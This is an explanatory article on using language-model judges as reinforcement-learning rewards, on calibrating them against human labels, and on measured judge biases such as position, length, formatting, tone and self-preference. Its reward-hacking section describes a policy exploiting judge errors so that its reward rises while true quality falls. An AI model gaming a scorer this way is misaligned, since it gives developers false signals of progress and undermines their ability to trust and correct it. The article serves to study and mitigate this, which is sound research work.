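# Language-Model Judges as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning, and Their Calibration Against Human Labels

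## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and how a judge is checked against people

In reinforcement learning, a scorer assigns a number to a computer program's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate example replies. The scorer may itself be a language model that grades the answers written by the model being trained.

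Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, the language model that grades its answers the *judge*, and the number each answer earns the *reward*. Judges make mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong. Developers therefore often test a judge against human labels before they train on its scores. The answers that people label for this purpose form a *calibration set*, which is usually small because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

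### From a prompt to an update

The training loop starts with a prompt from a dataset, such as a message from someone whose landlord has kept a deposit. The policy writes several answers, which differ because it samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from its own probabilities. The scorer reads each answer and returns a number. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make higher-scored answers more probable and lower-scored ones less so. The loop repeats with the updated policy and new prompts.

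*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes each token as a separate action, with a reward that typically arrives only once, at the end of the answer. Because a single reward covers the whole answer, when a reply scores poorly for one false sentence, the update also lowers the probability of the sound sentences around it.

Training also needs many scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO (worked through below), used a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers per question. One pass over such a pool would require more than nine million scores, far more than people could supply.

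Most versions of the loop use two methods to restrain changes to the policy. The first, clipping, limits how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in any one update. In a worked example from Yamani's *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, an answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 1.4, but the update counts the ratio as 1.2. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training.

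### Programs, reward models and judges

A *rule-based reward* is a score that a program computes. The program might compare a final answer with the reference answer, run code against tests, or check that a reply follows a required format.

A *reward model* is a neural network that outputs a single number and no explanation. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer:

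chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points to 88 percent.

Unlike a reward model, a judge works from written instructions and usually produces a written verdict, from which the training code extracts the score. A developer can change the judge's criteria by editing the prompt, with no new preference data. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) groups all these scorers as *proxy rewards*, since each stands in for a true reward that nobody can compute directly.

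A program can check little in open-ended conversation. It can count words or look for a forbidden phrase, but it can't tell whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or answers their question, and two excellent replies may have hardly a word in common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training on tasks like these still relies mainly on feedback from people or AI, delivered through a reward model or a judge.

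People did the judging before language models did. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of short clips of behaviour and used it to train agents in games and simulated robotics. OpenAI researchers applied the method to written summaries in 2020 and to general instruction-following with InstructGPT in 2022. Also in 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to make the comparisons about harmlessness, and Lee and colleagues at Google later found that AI preferences could substitute for human ones at scale. The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" spread from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who used judges to compare chatbots. Training on judges' verdicts became common afterwards.

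The simplest judging format is single scoring, in which the judge reads one answer and gives it a grade, such as a whole number from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, so Liu and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. A judge that assigns 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8 yields a reward of 7.4.

In a comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. Many people find this easier than assigning a number, and it may also suit language-model judges. However, scoring eight answers individually takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28.

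A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, which the judge may apply one at a time. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest scoring method, in which the judge marks each criterion as passed or failed and the reward is the fraction passed, so a reply that meets seven of ten criteria earns 0.7. Other rubrics give some criteria more weight. A rubric makes it easier to see where a score came from, though the judge can still be wrong about any criterion.

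### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. It compares the answers to one prompt with each other and uses no outside standard. Each answer's *advantage* is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less, and the size of the advantage scales the push.

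If a judge scores four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4, the average is 6. The squared distances from the average are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. Dividing by three, one less than the number of answers, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 1.63. The best answer is 2 points above the average, so its advantage is 2 / 1.63, or about +1.22.

| Case | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
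| Scores as given | 8, 6, 6, 4 | +1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 |
| 3 points added to every answer | 11, 9, 9, 7 | +1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 |
| 3 points added to the last answer only | 8, 6, 6, 7 | +1.31, −0.78, −0.78, +0.26 |

A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount does no harm here, as long as the inflated scores still fit on the scale. But suppose the judge gives long answers 3 extra points, and the last answer, the worst of the four, is also the longest. That answer's advantage becomes positive, so training reinforces it and suppresses the two middling answers, even though their scores have not changed.

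Published examples differ in how they calculate the standard deviation used to scale advantages. Yamani's code, like the table, divides by one less than the number of answers, which gives advantages of ±0.94 when four of eight answers are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) divides by the full number, which would give ±1. The choice rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor without changing their signs.

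Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it can give random variation in a judge's grades for four equally good answers as much weight as a real difference in quality. Scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect as a bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

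When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Equal scores are common with pass-or-fail rewards. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that in 44 percent of groups of eight, all the answers would pass or all would fail.

If all four answers to a prompt are bad and the judge fails them all, their scores are equal and none receives an advantage. If the judge passes one by mistake, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 and that bad answer receives an advantage of +1.5. A mistaken 10 among three 6s also receives +1.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attributes instability in training to this mechanism, in which one spuriously extreme score shifts the group's average and spread and receives an outsized advantage.

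### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scorer rather than by doing the task better, whether or not it intends to. In the example above, when the policy happens to write a long, poor answer and the judge rewards it, training makes similar answers more likely, so the judge has more chances to repeat its error.

In reward hacking, the reward typically rises while true quality falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this pattern for reward models trained on limited preference data, and notes that it worsens as the policy's answers become less like those in the data. It can also happen with language-model judges. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using a somewhat larger model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answers,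 the true reward collapsed once the policy began to exploit the judge.

Some of a judge's errors harm training much more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scorers, most of them on tasks with a reference answer. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. Wrongly accepted answers are worse if the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers the acceptance. Those errors can stall or ruin a run, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A check on a judge should therefore record which answers it gets wrong as well as how many.

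### Checking a judge against people

Writers on this subject use the word "calibrate" in three senses. The first is choosing a judge, or rewriting its prompt, until its grades match those of people. The second is correcting the judge's scores by arithmetic, without changing the judge. The third is the older statistical sense, here called *probability calibration*, which means matching confidence to accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. A judge can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 90 percent of answers but always reports 99 percent confidence grades well but has poor probability calibration.

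Calibration, in the sense of choosing and tuning a judge, begins with a sample of answers, which should come from the policy to be trained, on the sort of prompts it will meet, and include several kinds of bad answer. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide built around an app that writes company mottos and colour schemes, recommends 30 to 50 examples, with more failures than passes because failures show the developer where the judge is too lenient. Some failures should be subtle, such as a grammatical motto that is slightly too formal for a children's playground.

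Several people then label each answer independently, using the same criteria as the judge and without seeing its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems that name items missing from the catalogue, lists among its weaknesses that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls human labels towards it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

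A developer cannot interpret a judge's agreement with human labelers without first measuring how often the labelers agree with each other, a step the Chrome guide does not include. If two careful people give the same label to 80 percent of answers, a judge that matches either of them 80 percent of the time is doing about as well as a third person would. Pushing the judge to 95 percent probably means fitting it to one person's habits.

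Raw agreement can mislead, because people who label almost everything "good" will agree often by luck. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 50 replies. Both call 30 good and 10 bad, and they disagree on the other 10, with each person calling five of those good. They agree on 80 percent of the replies. Each called 70 percent good, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

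Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if two people agree on most replies. Suppose the same two people both call 44 replies good and one bad, and disagree on five, three of which only the first person calls good. Agreement rises to 90 percent, but kappa drops to 0.23 because chance alone would now produce 87 percent agreement. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to using kappa to choose judges partly for this reason, and partly because it measures consistency between two labellers rather than whether the judge is right. The second objection is weaker for dialogue, where human labels are opinions and there is no independent truth to check them against. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, handles more than two labellers and numerical grades.

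The developer then runs the judge on the labelled answers, reads its explanations where its judgments differ from the human labels, and revises its prompt or rubric. The Chrome guide suggests repeating this until agreement reaches a target, for example 85 percent. It also advises running the judge several times on identical inputs, because a judge whose results vary on the same input cannot reliably match human labels.

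Each revision fits the prompt slightly more closely to the answers used to revise it. An instruction that bans one phrase, for example, may fix three errors in that set and none elsewhere. The last step is therefore to test the prompt on labels that played no part in the revisions. The guide sets aside 20 labels for this test and treats a sharp fall in agreement as a sign of overfitting. If a developer studies the failures in this held-out set and revises the prompt again, the set becomes tuning data and can't be used for another test.

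### What to measure

For pass-or-fail verdicts, *accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human label. It combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it accepts. Some papers use the medical terms *sensitivity* for the TPR and *specificity* for one minus the FPR.

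If a judge accepts 45 of 50 answers that people labelled good and 10 of 50 that they labelled bad, its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9, its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.2 and its accuracy is 85 percent. Early in training on a hard task, the mix might instead be 10 good answers and 90 bad ones. At the same rates, the judge accepts 9 good answers and 18 bad ones. Its accuracy falls only to 81 percent, but two thirds of the answers it rewards are now bad.

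Accuracy can also favour the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges for detecting safety violations in a set of 1,000 responses, 8.3 percent of which were violations. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and correctly cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses. The second caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. The second has higher accuracy, 90 percent against 85, because most of the responses are harmless, even though it misses far more violations. They recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless responses cleared, and does not depend on how common each label is. The first judge scores 0.81 on this measure and the second 0.75. The theoretical basis for the choice is Youden's J, the share of violations caught minus the share of harmless responses wrongly flagged. Balanced accuracy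 equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second.

Graded scores should be compared using a *rank correlation*, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches people's and ignores the scale. The common version, Spearman's, runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If a judge ranks five answers as people do except for swapping the top two, the correlation is 0.9. GRPO depends on the order within each prompt's group of answers. A correlation computed over all prompts together can be high because easy prompts draw better answers and the judge scores them higher, but GRPO removes that difference between prompts when it subtracts the group average.

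*Expected calibration error* measures probability calibration. The developer sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 90 percent confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 verdicts at 60 percent confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A low value does not make a judge useful, because a judge that decides by coin toss and always reports 50 percent confidence would be right about half the time and have an error near zero.

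### Correcting a pass rate, and when the correction fails

The two error rates determine how a judge distorts any overall pass rate. Good answers pass at the TPR and bad ones at the FPR, so

pass rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true quality rate

where the true quality rate is the share of answers that people would call good. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, a policy whose answers are good half the time shows a pass rate of 0.55. If training lifts the true rate to 0.6, the pass rate becomes 0.62. A ten-point gain appears as seven points. This judge flatters weak policies and undersells strong ones, with the crossover at a true rate of two thirds.

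Youden's J (TPR − FPR) also affects training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is zero, the scores contain no information about quality, and when it is negative, training reinforces bad answers. The derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, so it doesn't cover errors the model can learn to exploit.

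Turning the formula round gives an estimate of true quality from the judge's pass rate:

true quality rate = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Inverting the formula turns the pass rates of 0.55 and 0.62 back into 0.5 and 0.6. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a calibration set to estimate the judge's two error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for the same errors without inverting the formula. It keeps the judge's pass rates as they are and adjusts the threshold that a model has to meet.

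The correction repairs an average but cannot identify which of the accepted answers were bad, which is the information GRPO needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) still applied it to individual rewards during training, after flipping 10 percent of the zeros and 20 percent of the ones at random. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training with the correction did better than training without it and came close to training on clean rewards. These conditions were favourable because the errors were random and their rates were known. Also, a correction that uses the same two rates for every answer only shifts and stretches the scores. GRPO's full standardization cancels both changes, so the correction can help only where the update keeps the original scale.

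The correction assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed since people labelled the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of good answers changes, provided those error rates stay the same. Training tends to change them. Suppose the policy learns to write long, confident, empty replies, and the judge's FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while its TPR stays at 0.9. The true share of good answers drops from 0.5 to 0.4, so the pass rate is now 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A developer who still corrects with the old rates gets (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.57, and concludes that the policy has improved.

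A judge's error rates can shift from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a scorer working without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 percent of bad answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how such shifts affect the correction, using two models that answered biology questions with known answers. The first model was ahead by 4.8 points, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge could hardly tell right from wrong in the first model's answers (J = 0.09) and did better with the second's (J = 0.38). The same problem can arise during training, because a policy after a thousand updates can differ from the original policy as two models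 do.

The remedy is to label new answers from the current policy. Fiedler's best method used separate labels for each model and got the sign right, but its estimate of about 15 points was too large. A good result on a fixed test set can't replace these new labels. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' agreement scores on a static test did not accurately reflect how the judges performed as rewards in training.

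### How much a small labelled set can show

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95 percent. Small calibration sets give wide intervals. A judge that matches people on 34 of 40 answers meets the 85 percent target, but its interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent. Matching on 17 of 20 held-out answers gives an interval from 64 to 95 percent. A set that small can't distinguish a version of a prompt that scores 80 percent from one that scores 85 percent.

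The error rates are even harder to estimate, because each depends on only part of the set. If ten of forty answers are bad, the false positive rate (FPR) is estimated from those ten alone. In the audit of recommendation systems, one catalogue had only three labels of the rarer class, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero, which is impossible for a proportion.

Correction then magnifies the uncertainty because it divides by J. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, using 50 human labels split equally between good and bad answers leaves a corrected rate of 0.5 uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, no matter how many answers the judge scores. With 200 labels, the uncertainty falls to about 7 points either way. Lee and colleagues calculate that around 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but in an easier case, where the corrected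 rate is zero and the interval is cut off at that end. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that none gave a steadier estimate after correction than averaging the same number of human labels.

The *bootstrap* produces intervals without a formula by drawing many new samples from the labelled set, with replacement, and recomputing the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. Of the 164 pairs that people had labelled, the judge was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study redrew both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, so that the final intervals included the uncertainty from the small calibration set. It then applied the correction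 to 65,704 pairs. Some of these paired comments from two human reviewers, and the calibration set had no pairs of that kind. The study assumes that the error rates carry over, and calls this assumption plausible but untested. Resampling cannot test it, because every new sample is drawn from the same 164 pairs.

Small labeled sets are least reliable for measuring rare false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts none of 20 bad answers, its true FPR could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 bad answers with no errors. Even then, the result applies only to bad answers like those in the sample.

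## Biases measured in judges of chat answers

Researchers can test a judge for a particular bias with few human labels. They show the judge a pair of answers, change one feature that has nothing to do with quality, and show it the pair again. If the verdict changes more often than it does when the pair is repeated unchanged, that feature affects the judge. Most published tests of this kind use chat answers.

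The first well-known results came from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions in eight categories with human votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80 percent of the time. The paper also described three biases: judges favoured answers because of their place in the prompt, because they were long, or because the judge had written them.

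*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports lower agreement. With a minimal prompt, five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B) matched the human label on 58 to 66 percent of 400 MT-Bench pairs. But Soumik treated a tie as a third possible label, and 24 percent of the human labels were ties. Four of the five judges almost never declared a tie, so they got most of the pairs that humans had labeled ties wrong, regardless of which answer they chose.

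### Position

Researchers measure position bias by swapping the two answers and querying the judge again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did this on 439 pairs in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, with two older judges and five from 2026. They also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15 verdicts in 100 after a swap and about 9 in 100 when given the same prompt again, which leaves a position bias of 6 in 100. The table gives this difference for several alterations, in changed verdicts per 100.

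| Alteration | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
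| Put a famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

These newer judges show little position bias, but it persists in some smaller ones. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), moving the worse answer to first place made 8 to 10 percent of correct verdicts wrong for DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 46 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Small judges are tempting for reinforcement learning because they are cheap and a training run needs so many scores.

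Lower cost also comes with bias in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. A 2026 language-model judge costs about 37 times as much per verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found position bias in all eight decision models they tested, ranging from 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. One of them, Clef, has a bias of 14 per 100, compared with 6 for the language model it is built on.

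Measured position bias also depends on the test. Soumik gave judges two identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, even from GPT-4o, which changed many verdicts in the swap test. A judge can call identical answers a tie, whereas Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and a prompt that required a winner. A developer who tests only with identical answers could therefore miss position bias in the close comparisons that arise in practice.

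### Length

The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. Soumik took short answers, averaging 64 words, and had a model expand them to an average of about 178 words without adding facts. The bias score is the share of the 50 pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Three judges favoured length: Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04). Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12), but this is a difference of six pairs and could be chance.

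As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. So even the judges that favor padded answers can detect missing content, and a preference for the longer answer isn't always a bias.

Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. The 2026 judges seem unaffected by padding on the worse answer. When the better answer is padded, they change 10 to 19 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, because they mark the answer down for padding despite instructions to ignore length. A test that pads only the worse answer can't reveal this bias, since marking that answer down leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

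A judge that scores longer answers higher encourages padding during training, but one that penalizes padding may lead the policy to leave out useful explanation.

### Formatting, tone and confidence

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. Each judge compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold type), with each version shown first half the time. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference varied by subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45).

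A judge's preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57 percent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, so the sample is weak evidence of what readers want in general, but it does suggest that people don't share the judges' near-unanimous preference.

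To test for tone bias, Lukassen and colleagues used answers from an earlier benchmark, CALM, that had been rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In one angry answer, the assistant asks whether it has to spell out a sum about the price of two cars. The 2026 judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it had such a tone. Changing the worse answer's tone in this way had almost no effect, because that answer was already losing.

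The judges' preference for calm answers may not be a bias. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Rewriting that answer in a furious or mournful tone may well remove its advantage, and a person might also prefer the calm answer. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only human judgments of the same rewrites could settle this. The same doubt applies to the judges' penalty for citations, because the citations were invented and some were implausible.

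Zhou and colleagues tested whether judges favor confident answers by rewriting the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6 percent of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 10 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35 percent. Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, lost 68 percent. Across all twelve biases they tested, general-purpose models with strong reasoning did better than specialized judges.

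Their measure counts only changes from right to wrong, not from wrong to right, which makes the better judges look somewhat worse than they are. Across all the tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a strong pull towards the biased answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so a good part of its apparent bias is ordinary instability.

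### Self-preference and author labels

A judge that writes good answers should rate them highly, so high marks alone don't show favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three other models to separate favouritism from answer quality. The paper measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave them. Against a Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3 percent and the panel gave it 54.5 percent, so if anything Qwen underrated itself. The Llama model gave Qwen only 50.0 percent, so comparing just the two models' ratings would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen. The panel was a fair but imperfect substitute for human annotators, choosing the same winner as they did on 74 of 100 pairs.

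By this measure, self-preference falls with size, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The smallest model's figure may reflect poor judgement more than bias towards its own answers. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time, so if they deserved to win only 8 percent of comparisons, it would show 42 points of self-preference without favouring them.

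Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite an estimate that such uncertainty accounts for about 90 percent of measured self-preference. Their own experiment removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a pool of 200, repeated 30 times. The same models then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source half the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

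In the raw averages, some judges seemed to strongly prefer their own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most of the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections near the top. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent grades. With those two excluded and with controls for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This result doesn't rule out favouritism based on style, because the selections had no style to recognize. Chen and colleagues found evidence that style matters. When another model rewrote both sides' answers in the same lively manner, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

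Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely and without naming the model. Judges graded a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction. Six raised grades for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised grades for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered grades for work labelled as another model's.

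The effect was weaker on written research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it reversed for feasibility, where the judges gave slightly lower scores to proposals labelled as their own. A developer can avoid most of this bias by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

### Role-play, where people disagree

Many of these tests rely on pairs with a known better answer, but dialogue often has none. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CharacterArena, a role-play test in which two models play the same character in the same scenario with the same simulated user. A judge then reads both conversations in full and picks the better one. To check the judges, five people independently labelled each of 200 conversation pairs, and the majority vote became the reference label.

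DeepSeek-R1, the best of the three judges tested, was right on 73.9 percent of the pairs on which all five people agreed. All three judges became less accurate as human agreement fell. In a separate comparison of trained models, agreement among three graduate students had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of only 0.473.

This disagreement limits how high a calibration target can sensibly be set. Suppose five people label 200 pairs, and they are unanimous on 80, split four to one on 60, and split three to two on the other 60. A labeller chosen at random would match the majority on an average of 80, 48 and 36 pairs respectively, or 82 percent overall. Even this figure overstates agreement, because the labeller's own vote helped to form the majority. A target of 85 percent would require the judge to agree with the majority more often than the labellers themselves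 do.

The 73.9 percent, however, comes from pairs on which the people all agreed, so human disagreement can't explain why the judge got about one in four wrong. The estimate is rough. Its margin of error would be 6 points either way if all 200 pairs had been unanimous, and the actual margin is wider because only some were.

A single accuracy figure combines errors on pairs where people agree with errors on pairs where they disagree, so it makes sense to report accuracy separately for each level of agreement. Errors on unanimous pairs are the ones worth fixing in the judge's prompt. When people split three to two, a better target is a preference of about 60 percent for the majority's choice. A judge that strongly favors one answer to such a pair gives the policy a strong signal where people disagree, and GRPO can amplify even a small difference in score because it divides by the standard deviation.

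### Countermeasures and their side effects

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders. Soumik did this and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. On MT-Bench, where people often call a tie, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the judge. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has superficial appeal, so every tie is a mistake. On that benchmark, the method lowered accuracy for every judge, and GPT-4o fell from 73.4 to 62.3 percent.

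If the judge supplies probabilities, averaging the two results avoids that loss and removes position bias by construction. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with the typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Either method doubles the number of calls to the judge.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduces some biases and worsens others. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74 to 87 percent and reduced its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. It also made GPT-4o, which had been neutral on length, prefer longer answers (+0.26).

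Soumik's most successful prompt on MT-Bench combined reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders. It raised agreement with people from 58.0 to 69.5 percent for Claude and from 63.5 to 71.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest figure in the study. But four of the five judges favored longer answers more strongly under this prompt than under the minimal one. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore get a reward that encourages padding more than the previous prompt did.

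Developers can also adjust for length directly. Ye and colleagues deduct from the reward once an answer nears a set limit, and the deduction grows with length up to a full point. This stops answers from growing far too long, but it doesn't deter padding in shorter ones. If the judge already punishes padding, the deduction could also push the policy towards answers that are too short. The length-controlled win rate, by contrast, adjusts a model's average score for the length of its answers. Like the correction for a judge's pass rate, it doesn't change individual rewards.

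Using a judge from a different model family than the policy's reduces self-preference, which seems to be small in large judges anyway. It reduces the other biases much less, because different families share them. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred markdown in Soumik's test. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both the 2026 language-model judges and the typed decision models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. A second judge from another family may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

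Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the biases through training. They had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers that displayed a biasing feature, such as a confident tone, and trained judges to prefer the sound answer. They trained both reward models and a judge that writes its verdicts, which they trained using GRPO with a reward for matching the human label. The table shows results, in percentages, for two judges based on Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with and without the extra data. "Altered pairs" have a biasing feature added, and JudgeBench is a separate test of judging ability.

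| Judge | Extra data | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts | No | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Written verdicts | Yes | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Reward model | No | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Reward model | Yes | 14.4 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 63.1 |

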